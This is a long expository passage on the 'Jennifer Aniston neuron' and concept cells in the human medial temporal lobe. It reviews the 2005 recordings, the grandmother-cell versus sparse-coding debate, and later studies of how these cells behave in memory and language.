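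In the same patient and session, a multi-unit on the other side of the brain showed the opposite pattern, responding to Aniston and Pitt together but not to either alone. This makes it less likely that the pictures of the couple were too cluttered for the patient to recognise Aniston. The patient may have thought of the couple as something distinct, though two recordings are weak evidence for this.

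A second cell on the same wire as the Aniston neuron responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant and to some other pictures. According to the supplement, without good spike sorting the two cells would have looked like one multi-unit that responded to both celebrities. A Mother Teresa cell shared a wire with the Halle Berry cell. At least in these examples, cells close together did not respond to similar people.

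The Halle Berry cell was in another patient's right anterior hippocampus. According to Quian Quiroga, it responded to four ordinary pictures of her, three pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a caricature of her and her written name. It did not respond to five caricatures of other people, seven other names or 78 other pictures. It also did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that weren't of Berry. This is better evidence of an abstract response than the Aniston cell, because Berry's mask hid her face and the cell also responded to her written name. The patient presumably needed to know about the Catwoman film, which Berry was promoting at the time, to connect her with the costume.

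A multi-unit in the left anterior hippocampus of another patient responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in New Delhi, both of which the patient had identified as the Sydney Opera House. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Bahai" or "Eiffel Tower". The response to the words suggests that the activity depended on what the patient believed the building to be, even when that belief was wrong, and not just on the similar shapes of the two buildings. However, a multi-unit combines the activity of several neurons, so one cell could have responded to the buildings and another to the words.

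### What the search left out

The two-stage search made the researchers much more likely to find invariant units. They started with things the patients probably knew, kept those that made a unit respond, and showed many views of them. So we can't infer from the 51 invariant units out of 132 what fraction of cells in the medial temporal lobe are invariant. The 861 units that didn't respond might have responded to something the researchers did not show.

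The search was unlikely to have produced invariance by accident, though, because a chance burst of firing in the morning would not make a cell respond to new views of the same person later in the day. The procedure tested selectivity less strictly. In the Aniston session, seven of the 87 pictures (8%) showed Aniston alone, and many of the rest were repeated views of a few other people and things.

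The experiment gave a good answer to one of the four questions behind "a neuron for X", whether some units respond to a particular person across very different pictures. It only partly answered another, whether those units respond to little else.

The 2005 study did not test whether the patients used the units for anything. The researchers did not silence or stimulate them, and the patients could do the face task without knowing who Aniston was. The patients also may not have needed these cells to recognise her. The paper notes that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, and Reddy adds that their older memories usually survive.

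The researchers therefore proposed that the cells help turn what a person sees into long-term memories. Reddy suggested that the medial temporal lobe might hold concepts that currently matter to someone until other areas store them permanently. Aniston was on the covers of most popular magazines around the time of the recordings, and some patients had recently visited the landmarks their cells responded to. If Reddy is right, people might have no such cells for an actor everyone has forgotten. The 2005 experiment did not test this. Later recordings provided more evidence about the cells' role in memory.

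The researchers thought the response probably developed as the patient encountered different pictures and words associated with the same person. They did not trace the connections that would explain how this happens.

### Why they did not claim one cell per person

Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that in a fully distributed code, each cell should respond to many pictures. They found instead that most cells ignored most pictures, and that one could in principle tell from very few cells whether a particular person was present. But they gave three reasons for not concluding that each cell stands for only one thing:

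- Some units responded to more than one person or object.
- In half an hour, they could test only a tiny fraction of the things a patient might recognise.
- They had found pictures that made the cells fire in this short time, which suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing.

The researchers found too many responsive cells for the simplest interpretation, that each cell responds to just one person, place or thing. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 of these. If each cell responded to only one, pictures of 90 of them should get a response from fewer than 1% of cells, but 13% of the recorded units responded. This could be partly because the researchers chose familiar pictures and because multi-units combine several cells. Later researchers estimated more carefully how many things each cell responds to.

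### Friends and grandmothers

The neuroscientist Charles Connor wrote a commentary, *Friends and grandmothers* (2005), for the same issue of *Nature*. He observed that no one wants to be accused of believing in grandmother cells, but that this one looked "for all the world" like a Jennifer Aniston cell. He wrote that 44 of the 137 units that responded were selective for one thing. These figures differ slightly from those in the published paper but match the counts in Reddy's thesis, so he was probably working from an earlier version of the analysis.

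Connor thought the contrast with Julia Roberts was especially informative. Both actresses have much the same arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, so a distributed code for visual features should use many of the same cells for both, and few cells should respond to one but not the other. He concluded that the code was extremely sparse, at least with respect to appearance.

But Connor doubted that appearance was the right standard, because these cells seemed to have more to do with memory. A different Aniston cell from the same study also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. He joked that a representation sparse in visual space might be distributed "in sitcom space". The supplement describes Kudrow as a similar-looking actress, so resemblance could also explain the response. The researchers had too little recording time to test which explanation was right.

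Another cell responded to the Sydney Opera House and to Aniston with Pitt. Connor suggested that the experiment might have created this link, since the patient had seen these pictures close together in time during the sessions. If so, researchers could sometimes find a cell "for" two things because they had taught the patient to associate them.

### How the cell got its name

Journalists were less interested in these complications. Gosline (2005) wrote in the *New Scientist* article *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell* that readers obsessed with *Friends* probably had at least one such cell. Khamsi (2005) was more cautious in *Jennifer Aniston strikes a nerve*, and quoted the neuroscientist Martin Tovee: "nobody's saying that it's a grandmother cell".

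In her *New York Times* article *A Neuron With Halle Berry's Name on It*, Blakeslee (2005) wrote that Berry's fans have "a Halle Berry cell or two", but she also reported Koch's warning that it was too soon to say that one neuron is dedicated to one object. The study could not show what every fan's brain contains. If a patient had only one or two Berry cells among the millions of cells in the hippocampus, a few dozen wires would almost certainly have missed them.

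The researchers' universities also encouraged the excitement. Caltech's press release *Single-Cell Recognition: A Halle Berry Brain Cell* (2005) quoted Fried calling individual neurons "thinking cells" and left out the three reasons for caution. It also said the Aniston cell responded to 30 of 87 pictures. The paper's figure shows the cell's responses to 30 pictures, but most of those responses are close to zero.

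The finding eventually became known by Jennifer Aniston's name rather than Halle Berry's, even though the Berry cell had responded to a wider range of things connected with its actress. Discover (2009) still used the "Halle Berry" neuron as its example. But Quian Quiroga had already given a lecture titled "The Jennifer Aniston neuron" in November 2008, according to Trend Hunter's *The Jennifer Aniston Neuron*, and in his 2013 account he called the Aniston cell "by far the most famous" of these neurons.

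As the name spread, some accounts got details wrong. KBIA (2012), a public radio station, reported that Fried had made the discovery while operating on patients, but the patients had been in bed looking at a laptop. Nautilus' *Finding the Concept That Is Jennifer Aniston in My Brain* (2013) put the cell in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. It also merged the famous cell with the one that responded to Kudrow, creating a set of responses that no cell in the study had produced, and concluded that the combined cell stood for Rachel, Aniston's character in *Friends*.

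## Grandmother cells or a sparse code, 2006 to 2017

A cell that responds to only one thing in a recording session may respond to many others that the researchers did not show. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and one of her cells responds to 50 of them, or 0.5%. Researchers show her 90 pictures of things chosen at random from the 10,000. The cell has a 99.5% chance of not responding to each picture, so the chance that it responds to none of them is 0.995^90, or 63.7%, and the chance that it responds to at least one is 36.3%.

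The chance that the cell responds to exactly one picture is 90 × 0.005 × 0.995^89, or 28.8%. The chance that it responds to at least one is 36.3%, so if it responds at all, there is a 79% chance that it responds to just one. Researchers could not tell such a cell, from that session alone, from a cell that responds to only one thing in the world.

If a cell responds to 0.5% of things, researchers who had found one thing that excites it would need to show about 600 more unrelated pictures to have a 95% chance of finding another. The 2005 testing sessions had room for about 90 pictures, mostly repeated views of about 14 people or things. About 94% of the time, the cell would not respond to any of the other 13.

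Simon Thorpe is sympathetic to the idea of grandmother cells, but even he acknowledges in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* that researchers seem to find selective cells too often for each to stand for only one thing.

### How many things a cell responds to

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, including Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch from the 2005 study, estimated from the recordings how many things a typical cell responds to. They defined sparseness as the fraction of things that a cell responds to, so a lower figure means a sparser code. If someone knows 10,000 things, the sparseness is 0.01% for a grandmother cell, which responds to only one of them, and 50% for a cell in a fully distributed code.

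They began by treating every sparseness between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to give more weight to values that made the observed responses more probable. For example, the probability that a cell responds to exactly one of 88 pictures is about 28% if the sparseness is 0.5%, 5% if it is 5%, and 0.9% if it is the grandmother cell's 0.01%. After one such response, 0.5% is the most likely of the three, but the others aren't ruled out. They therefore combined all the units in each session, including those that responded to nothing, and averaged the results over 34 sessions with 11 patients and 1,425 units.

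The answer depended on how far a unit's firing had to rise above its usual level to count as a response.

| Threshold for a response | Most likely sparseness | Average estimate | Sparseness is 95% likely to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 0.23% | 0.54% | 1.4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.70% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Waydo and colleagues concluded that the sparseness was probably between 0.2% and 1%. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so at 0.54% a typical picture would activate about 5 million of them, and at 0.23% a little over 2 million. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them at a sparseness of 0.54%.

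Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues used this analysis in a 2008 article, *Sparse but not "Grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe*. According to Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), the 2008 article estimated that about two in every thousand cells, or 2 million, respond to a familiar object, and that each cell may respond to 50 to 150 objects. These two figures come from different estimates in the 2006 paper. If only two in every thousand cells respond to each object, the average cell responds to 20 to 60 objects, which is still far more than one, so the conclusion in the 2008 article's title still holds.

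The estimates could be too high because the patients saw familiar pictures and the wires missed most nearby cells. A four-wire probe in the hippocampus can have 120 to 140 cells within range, but researchers usually identified only one to five units per electrode. The rest may be silent because they respond to very little. The estimates could also be too low if some of the unresponsive units aren't involved in representing objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of those units, the average estimates rose to 0.9% and 1.8%.

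They also considered that the cells might signal that something is recent or familiar rather than identify it. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking. The measured sparseness would be the same, but each cell would respond to far fewer things. The idea is similar to Reddy's suggestion that the region holds concepts that currently matter to someone.

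### One population of cells or two

The method assumes that all cells have the same sparseness, but the recordings give a reason to doubt this. At a sparseness of 0.54%, Waydo and colleagues expected about 16 units in a typical session to respond to about 18 pictures. They found about 8 units responding to about 16 pictures. They thought the model fitted well overall, since sessions varied in size and the model came reasonably close on how often two units responded to the same picture. But only half the expected number of units responded, and each responded to about two pictures instead of 1.3. This pattern would appear if a few cells respond to many things and most respond to almost nothing.

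The physicists Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, analysed the 2005 data on the assumption that the cells fall into two populations. They found that less than about 5% of the detected cells belonged to a distributed code. The rest responded so rarely that, after allowing for undetected silent cells, they could be grandmother cells for 100,000 or more categories. There might be 30 times as many silent cells as reported ones. The analysis shows that the recordings are compatible with grandmother cells, but it is weak evidence that such cells exist, because it depends on a large number of cells whose responses nobody has observed.

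Collins and Jin also answered the common theoretical objection that a local code would need far too many neurons. They cite Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski's 1992 work, among others, for this objection. They agree that it holds for the input to a memory system, which has to represent anything a person might see, but they argue that the memory itself needs cells only for things the person has stored.

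They illustrate this with a model by Baum, Moody and Wilczek. Suppose 1,000 input cells represent people's properties, and each person activates 50 of them. One memory cell receives connections from the 50 that Aniston activates. A full view of her activates all 50, and a view that shows only a quarter of her properties activates about 12. An unrelated person activates two or three of them by chance. If the memory cell fires whenever more than, say, eight of its inputs are active, it will respond to Aniston even when the view is incomplete, and almost never to an unrelated person.

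In this model, recordings from the input cells would show a distributed code, while recordings from the memory cells would show a local code. So finding a distributed code in one group of cells does not rule out grandmother cells that receive signals from that group.

### Bowers and his critics

Psychologists were having a related argument about their models. In parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, an artificial network represents a word or object as a pattern across many units. Supporters often claimed these models were more like the brain than "localist" models, which have a unit for each word. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (*Psychological Review*, 2009), Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued instead that localist models gave a better account of single-cell recordings.

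Bowers later explained in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* (2017) that a grandmother cell responds most strongly to one familiar thing and may respond more weakly to similar things. On his account, the brain identifies the thing when the cell's firing passes a threshold, and more than one cell can code for the same person. He had used a well-known model of reading to illustrate this. When the model receives "blur", its unit for "blur" becomes strongly active, but its unit for "blue" becomes partly active too. In Bowers's terms, the "blue" unit responds to both words but codes only for "blue".

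David Plaut and James McClelland, who had both built PDP models, replied in the same journal. They thought Bowers had treated two questions as one: which units become active, and where the network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word lies in the connections between one word unit and its letters. Without that unit, the model no longer treats "time" as a word, so the knowledge is local. But recording a selective cell in a brain doesn't show that the brain stores knowledge locally, because a selective response could result from either local or distributed storage.

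They also asked what counts as one thing. Their example was the piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he must have recognised it from his experience of other toast. A single unit for all toast could not distinguish white toast from brown, or buttered from dry. More units would allow finer distinctions, but some further difference would always matter in some situation. If every piece of toast he had ever seen had its own unit, recognising a new piece would depend on many of these units, and the code would no longer be local.

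In his 2010 reply, Bowers answered a similar example about a tulip on McClelland's dining table. He argued that the tulip would need its own unit only if McClelland could tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit could identify it, while cells at earlier stages of vision represented its particular colour and shape. This is a good answer to the claim that there are too many objects for grandmother cells, but it is less convincing about how people learn finer distinctions. If McClelland took up gardening, he would presumably need new units for varieties that had all activated the same unit before. In this answer, Bowers did not explain how those units would form.

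Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* that local, distributed and grandmother-cell codes are hard to tell apart in real data and seem to lie on one continuum, so researchers should measure how sparse a code is. They also doubted that the whole brain uses one scheme. The evidence suggested distributed codes in the first sensory areas and sparser, more invariant codes in higher areas.

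### Where they disagreed about facts and where about words

Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things each cell responds to might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that Waydo and colleagues had estimated the fraction of distinct things that a cell responds to. If each cell responded to only one thing and that fraction was 0.2%, there could be only 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500 things in total, which they considered far too few.

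They were right about what the calculation meant, but 500 is too few only if the cells represent everything a person can recognise. If they instead keep track of the few hundred things that have recently mattered to someone, 500 is about right, and each cell could stand for one thing at a time. The analysis is strong evidence against permanent grandmother cells for everyone a patient knows, but much weaker evidence against temporary ones.

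Researchers could also agree on how a cell fired but disagree on whether it was a grandmother cell, because they defined the term differently. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second when a patient sees Jennifer Aniston, five times a second when she sees Lisa Kudrow, and hardly at all otherwise. Bowers could call this a grandmother cell if the rest of the brain treats only the higher rate as a sign of Aniston. It wouldn't meet Gross's strict definition, because it responds to two people. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman could describe it as very sparse.

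Even people who took grandmother cells seriously disagreed about the definition. In a comment on Bowers's 2017 article, the psychologist Max Coltheart objected to calling one's grandmother a "familiar category", since she is one person and a category is a class. His definition excludes a cell for tulips in general.

In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) argued that localist representation is widespread in the brain. He complained that Plaut and McClelland's objections were mostly theoretical, while his theory was based on four decades of recordings. But the recordings did not settle the matter. McClelland had described place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, as part of a distributed code because the same cell can represent very different places in different environments. Roy thought this statement might inadvertently support his own view, presumably because it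 still describes a single cell as representing a place.

The question about words depends on a factual one about how other cells use the signal. Bowers's description is useful if a high firing rate in one cell is enough for them to identify Aniston, but misleading if they always combine it with signals from many others. Recording the cell's responses to more pictures cannot show which is true.

### Face cells that respond along an axis

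Monkeys' visual cortex is a better place to test theories of recognition than the human hippocampus, because people can recognise familiar faces largely without the hippocampus. Rolls (2016), in *Cortical coding*, reviewed decades of recordings from this area of the monkey brain and found no evidence for grandmother cells. Like Gross, he found that face cells respond to several faces, more strongly to some than to others.

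Rolls measures sparseness from these graded responses by dividing the square of a cell's average firing rate by the average of its squared rates. Firing rates of 20, 0, 0 and 0 to four pictures give 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25, the lowest value possible with four pictures. Rates of 20, 10, 6 and 4 give 100 ÷ 138 = 0.72. In an experiment with 68 pictures, a cell that responded to only one would have scored 0.015. The cells averaged 0.65, and none came close to 0.015.

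Rolls acknowledges that even this does not exclude grandmother cells. At least ten times as many cells did not respond to any of the 68 pictures, and some of them might respond only to a single thing that nobody has tested. He thinks this unlikely, because none of his team's studies has found a cell nearly that selective.

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Le Chang and Doris Tsao proposed a simple rule for the graded responses. They described each face by 50 numbers that specify how it differs from other faces, which make it a point in a 50-dimensional "face space". They showed monkeys unfamiliar human faces and found that cells in the inferior temporal cortex responded to a face's position along particular axes of this space. According to Bowers, the pattern of responses across about 200 cells represented each face.

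A cell of this kind can easily look as if it is tuned to one person. For example, a face space might have only two dimensions, face width and forehead height, with the average face at (0, 0). A cell fires more for wider faces and ignores forehead height. If the test pictures include one very wide face at (3, 0), and the other faces have widths between −1 and 1, the cell will fire strongly to only one person. More photographs of that person from the front will not reveal the mistake, because the face is wide in all of them. But a stranger at (3, −2), with a much lower forehead, would excite the cell just as much. In a space with 50 dimensions, faces can differ in 49 independent ways without changing the cell's response.

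This is a good reason to doubt that a face cell identifies one person, but it cannot explain every selective cell. For example, the Halle Berry cell responded to her written name, which has no position in a space of faces.

Chang and Tsao claimed that their results disproved a "long-standing assumption that single face cells encode individual faces". Quian Quiroga agreed in a commentary that the results might end the dispute about grandmother cells in the visual cortex. Bowers replied that Chang and Tsao had tested a theory nobody held. Grandmother cells are supposed to represent familiar things, so no one should expect a monkey to have a cell for a human stranger. Tsao had said in an interview that a brain could not have a cell for each of the world's 6 billion people, but a person would need cells only for the people they knew.

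Bowers was right that the experiment could not rule out his version of the theory. The cells Chang and Tsao described could even be the distributed input from which grandmother cells elsewhere learn to recognise familiar faces, as in the model Collins and Jin discussed. A better test would use many individuals the monkeys knew well. If the cells still responded equally to familiar individuals who shared a position on an axis, that would count against grandmother cells in the areas tested.

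However, surviving the wrong test is not enough to support the theory. *The Value of Failure in Science*, which includes a history of the idea, criticises attempts to revive it just because grandmother cells are possible, which it considers too weak a standard of success.

### Whether selective cells contribute to recognition

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, were willing to accept that such cells exist, but doubted that they do much. They imagined a machine that measures a person's weight, blood sugar and so on, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. A light on the machine turns red for pie and green for salad. The light reliably indicates what the machine will serve, but removing it would not change what the machine serves.

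They describe three ways in which a brain might connect grandmother cells:

- The cells might be dead ends, like the light, with no influence on behaviour.
- They might be a bottleneck, so that nearly all the information about one's grandmother has to pass through them before one can greet her.
- They might be one route among many, so that behaviour would change little without them.

Thomas and French think the last is the most likely. Their main evidence is a 2002 study by Thomas, Marc Van Hulle and Rufin Vogels, which used Vogels's recordings of 219 cells in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. The monkeys had learned to distinguish about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 other pictures, including some of flowers and ferns. A computer program looked for patterns in the cells' responses and used them to tell whether a monkey had seen a tree. It was right 83% of the time on average.

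Of the 219 cells, 57 responded only to trees or only to other things. When Thomas and her colleagues left these cells out of the analysis, the program did about as well as before. But when they left out 49 cells that responded to both categories and preferred one, its performance fell sharply. This was probably because each selective cell responded to only a few of the pictures in its category. In the terms used for the Aniston neuron, these cells had high precision but poor recall, and even together they did not respond to all the trees. Each broadly tuned cell was less reliable but gave some evidence about many pictures, and the program could add up this evidence.

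The study's most important weakness is that nobody silenced any cells in a monkey. The researchers removed the cells' data from a program, and the monkey's brain may use those cells differently from the program. Bowers endorses a similar criticism that Bruno Rossion and Jessica Taubert made of Chang and Tsao, that a program may be able to read information from cells that are not important for the task. A program may also do without cells that the brain needs. Researchers can avoid this problem in artificial networks by removing the units themselves.

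The selective cells in the study were also poor candidates for grandmother cells. A cell that responds to only a few of 200 trees is a poor detector of trees. It might help distinguish an oak from a pine, but the task did not require that.

Thomas and French also argue that if a small group of cells were necessary for recognising one's grandmother, some people with brain damage should lose the ability to recognise her and nobody else, as Portnoy lost his mother in Lettvin's story. They know of no such case. A review of 79 patients with problems recognising particular categories found that most had lost broad categories of living things, such as animals or fruit and vegetables, and none had lost just one familiar thing.

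They anticipate the reply that the grandmother cells for one person might be scattered, so that no injury could destroy them all without destroying much else. They think this unlikely because neighbouring cells in the visual cortex usually respond to similar things. But that does not seem to hold in the medial temporal lobe, where the same wire recorded the Aniston neuron and a cell that responded to Kobe Bryant. If millions of cells respond to each person and lie among cells for other people, a small injury would slightly weaken the response to many people without eliminating the response to any of them. The absence of real Portnoys is therefore evidence against a small, separate cluster of cells for each person, but not against scattered cells.

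Thomas and French make a more defensible claim in their conclusion, where they write only that a causal role "remains to be demonstrated". But the 2005 researchers had proposed that such cells help form memories, and we can't learn whether they do from a program that sorts trees or from patients who can't recognise animals.

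## What concept cells do in memory and language, 2009 to 2026

Researchers proposed in 2005 that cells like the Aniston neuron help to form memories, and the timing of the cells' responses fits this. Cells in the higher visual areas respond to a picture after about 100 to 150 milliseconds. These areas connect directly to the medial temporal lobe, but in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008) recorded 3,278 neurons from 35 patients and found that cells there took about 300 milliseconds on average. Cells that respond so late probably don't identify the face, but they could use the result.

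Quian Quiroga came to call these neurons concept cells because they seem to respond to the idea of a person, place or thing, however it is presented. To test this, researchers had to use more than pictures.

### Written and spoken names

In 2009, Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed patients three pictures of each person or object and the written name, and played the name in a computer-generated voice. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes two of the cells they found. One, in the left anterior hippocampus, responded to all three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to Saddam Hussein's pictures and his written and spoken name, and to nothing else in the test.

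A cell that also responds to a spoken name can't simply be detecting something in the photographs, because a spoken name has no visual features. But many cells don't respond to names. *Plugging in to Human Memory* (Quian Quiroga, 2019) reports that about half of the hippocampal cells that respond to a picture of a person also respond to the person's name, compared with 20 to 30% in the amygdala. In the parahippocampal cortex, next to the hippocampus, about half the cells respond consistently to different pictures of the same thing but not to its name.

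Some cells responded to the researchers, whom the patients had met only in hospital. Zimmer pointed out in *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* (2009) that the cells must have developed these responses very quickly.

The earlier studies had shown each picture only six times, too few to tell whether a cell responded equally to different pictures of the same person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore presented each picture and name 30 times. They recorded 450 units in six patients and found 35 that responded to at least one picture or name. Some responded to more than one person, making 47 pairings of a unit with a person. In 36 of these (77%), the unit responded consistently to the person's pictures. In 28%, it also responded to both the written and the spoken name.

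They then took pairs of stimuli that both made a unit respond, and tested whether the responses differed.

| Stimuli compared | Pairs that differed in strength | Pairs that differed in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of the same person | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

For 28 of the 35 units, a computer program could not tell from the number of spikes which picture of the same person the patient was looking at. The unit's activity usually carried information about who was in the picture but not about how they looked. Face cells in the visual cortex, by contrast, give graded responses. Names produced different responses more often, probably because they reach the cells by different routes.

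### Thinking of someone who isn't there

A name might also make a patient picture the person's face. Kreiman, Koch and Fried found in 2000 that cells that fire when a patient sees a picture can also fire when the patient imagines it. A cell that fires in response to the word "Oprah" may therefore be responding to whatever the patient is thinking of, and its firing doesn't show that it receives signals about the word itself.

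In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), Moran Cerf and colleagues chose four images for each patient, each of which made a different unit fire. They then showed the patient an equal mixture of two of the images, such as Marilyn Monroe and Michael Jackson, and the patient tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. A computer continuously adjusted the mixture according to the units' firing. If the Monroe unit fired more and the Jackson unit fired less, Monroe became clearer and Jackson faded.

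Patients succeeded about 70% of the time, according to UCLA Health's *Mind over matter*. Journal of Young Investigators' *Brainpower* reports that the rate fell below one third when they could not see the effect on the screen. Seeing the screen may have helped them concentrate, but it also created a feedback loop, because a clearer picture of Monroe would excite the Monroe unit, which would make the picture clearer still. Some of the successes may therefore have come from a small effect of thought that the loop amplified.

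The patients thought about Monroe, and presumably a great many cells responded, so they were not controlling single cells the way someone moves a single finger. Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* claimed that most cells for other people and concepts were unaffected, but recordings from a few dozen wires could not have shown this. The experiment does show that the firing depends partly on attention, because the initial mixture contained both people equally.

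Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, found a similar effect without giving patients any control over the screen. They studied 61 concept cells in 12 patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of the cells responded, after a delay, to a picture of something other than their preferred concept if the patient had to compare the two. They did not respond to the same picture when the task did not require this comparison.

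Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2024) found hippocampal cells that responded to a particular noun and became active again when the patient read a pronoun that referred to it. Suppose a cell fires to the name "Aniston", and the patient reads, "Aniston met Pitt, and she ordered coffee." The word "she" can refer to many people, so if the cell fires to it here but not when it refers to someone else, the cell's response must depend on the patient's understanding of the sentence.

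Concept cells respond when someone follows a text, but they may not help the person understand it. Another part of the brain might first work out who "she" is, and the cell might then respond to the result. The recordings cannot show whether a patient without these cells would misunderstand the sentence.

### The building blocks of memory

In 2012, Quian Quiroga proposed that concept cells are the building blocks of declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events. His 2019 account gives the example of meeting a friend at a favourite café. One group of concept cells in the medial temporal lobe stands for the friend and another for the café, and neither group represents any particular occasion. The meeting causes some of these cells to respond to both, which links the two groups. When the person later thinks of the café, the shared cells help activate the rest of the friend's group,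 which in turn activates the areas of cortex that store most of the detail, such as the friend's face and voice.

The groups of neurons that represent two related things need to overlap enough to link them but not enough to confuse them. If each group contains 2 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes, two unrelated groups would share about 4,000 cells by chance. Quian Quiroga estimates that the groups for closely related things share about 4% of their cells, which would be 80,000, or 20 times the chance level. The other 96% of each group would still be distinct.

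The thesis could be wrong in several ways:

- Learning that two things belong together might not change how the cells respond.
- A cell might respond to several people because they look alike and not because the patient associates them.
- A person's cells might respond differently in each remembered event, so there would be no fixed block to reuse.
- People might remember events just as well without the cells.

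### Learning that two things belong together

In 2015, Matias Ison and colleagues tested whether learning changes the cells' responses. They chose a person who made a cell fire and a place that didn't, and showed the patient an edited photograph of the person at the place. After the patient had learned the pairing, the researchers showed the place alone.

On average, the cells now fired more to that place, but not to places that the patient had learned to associate with other people. The same happened in reverse for cells that had originally responded to a place. About 40% of the cells came to respond to the associated picture. Learning reduced the difference between the responses to the original picture and its partner by an average factor of 5.5. The change was abrupt and came when the patient learned the association, sometimes after a single showing. This speed matters because people usually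 have only one chance to remember an event.

The building-blocks thesis predicts this result, but there is another possible explanation. A patient who has learned to associate Clinton with the Eiffel Tower will probably think of Clinton when they see the tower, and a Clinton cell can fire when someone merely thinks of him. The association might be stored elsewhere, and the cell might respond after the patient has retrieved it.

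The 40% figure is also problematically high. If that many of the cells that respond to a person came to respond to everything associated with that person, they would soon respond to almost everything. In 2016, Emanuela De Falco and colleagues looked for older associations in screening sessions, where patients had not been asked to learn anything. They asked patients how closely some of the things that excited the cells were related. For the rest, they counted how often web pages mentioned two things together, adjusting for how often each appeared alone.

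When a cell responded to two things, the things tended to be related, and the patients' own ratings showed this more clearly than the web counts did. This supports Connor's joke about "sitcom space", at least as a general account of the cells. But even when two things were closely related, a cell that responded to one had only about a 4% chance of responding to the other. Quian Quiroga suggests that cells lose most new associations unless the person returns to those associations. Nobody has followed the same cells long enough to see the rate fall from 40% to 4%, and in Ison's experiment the new responses stayed at the same level after learning.

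Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, studied cells that fired to several things and compared each cell's responses to them. In about 80% of cases, they could not tell from a cell's firing which one the patient was seeing. One such cell responded to the actors Kris Kristofferson, Kenny Rogers and Mel Gibson. If it responded equally to all three, the rest of the brain would need signals from other cells to identify the actor. The 80% result counts against Bowers's suggestion that a cell might identify one person by a higher firing rate, at least for well-established associations.

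### Which people have cells

If the cells support memories of events, more of them should respond to people who matter to the patient. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reviews recordings in which pictures of the patients' families and of the researchers were the most likely to produce a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers. One cell responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, when it was all over the news, although the patient reported no particular interest in the royal family.

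These findings fit Reddy's suggestion that the region holds concepts that currently matter to someone, but they don't show that cells stop responding to a concept when it stops mattering. Quian Quiroga expects the patients' cells that responded to the researchers to stop doing so, because the researchers did not keep in touch, but the electrodes had to come out long before anyone could check.

The cells also keep responding to pictures that are no longer new. Rey and colleagues showed pictures 25 to 35 times each to four patients. Responses weakened over roughly the first 15 showings, then settled at a level still above the cells' usual firing rate.

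### One person in two stories

In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. A rat's cell might fire in one corner of a box during one task but not another. This could help keep memories of similar events apart. If human cells worked the same way, a cell might respond to a friend at the café but not to the same friend at the office, and no fixed set of cells would represent the friend across memories.

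Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with nine patients. Each patient learned four short stories, usually two about each of two people. In one, the narrator meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Patients saw pictures for each story while they listened to or read it, and later retold it from a cue. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

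Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the people or places than to the other while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about the same person or place. The researchers could follow 22 of these units while patients retold the stories, and none responded differently between stories. A program that used all the units could tell which person or place a story featured 84% of the time during learning, but it identified the story only 46% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between two.

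When patients retold the stories, the firing didn't depend on which story it was. They saw no photograph of the person during the retelling, which counters the objection that the responses were the same because both stories used the same photograph. The researchers also tested whether the responses were similar enough to count as equivalent, instead of just failing to find a difference, and at least 95% of the responses they tested were.

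The experiment was less suited to finding cells that respond to a whole story, because the researchers had searched in advance for people and places that made a cell fire, but not for stories. If 0.2% of cells responded to a particular story, testing 737 units with four stories each should have produced about six responses, so finding none would be surprising. If only 0.05% did, we would expect one or two responses and could easily find none. The results therefore count against common story cells, but not against very rare ones.

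Rey and colleagues suggest that people keep memories separate by activating different combinations of cell groups. The Jackie Chan cells would fire the same way in both stories, but the waterfall cells would fire with them in only one. They acknowledge that nobody has compared humans and other animals on the same task.

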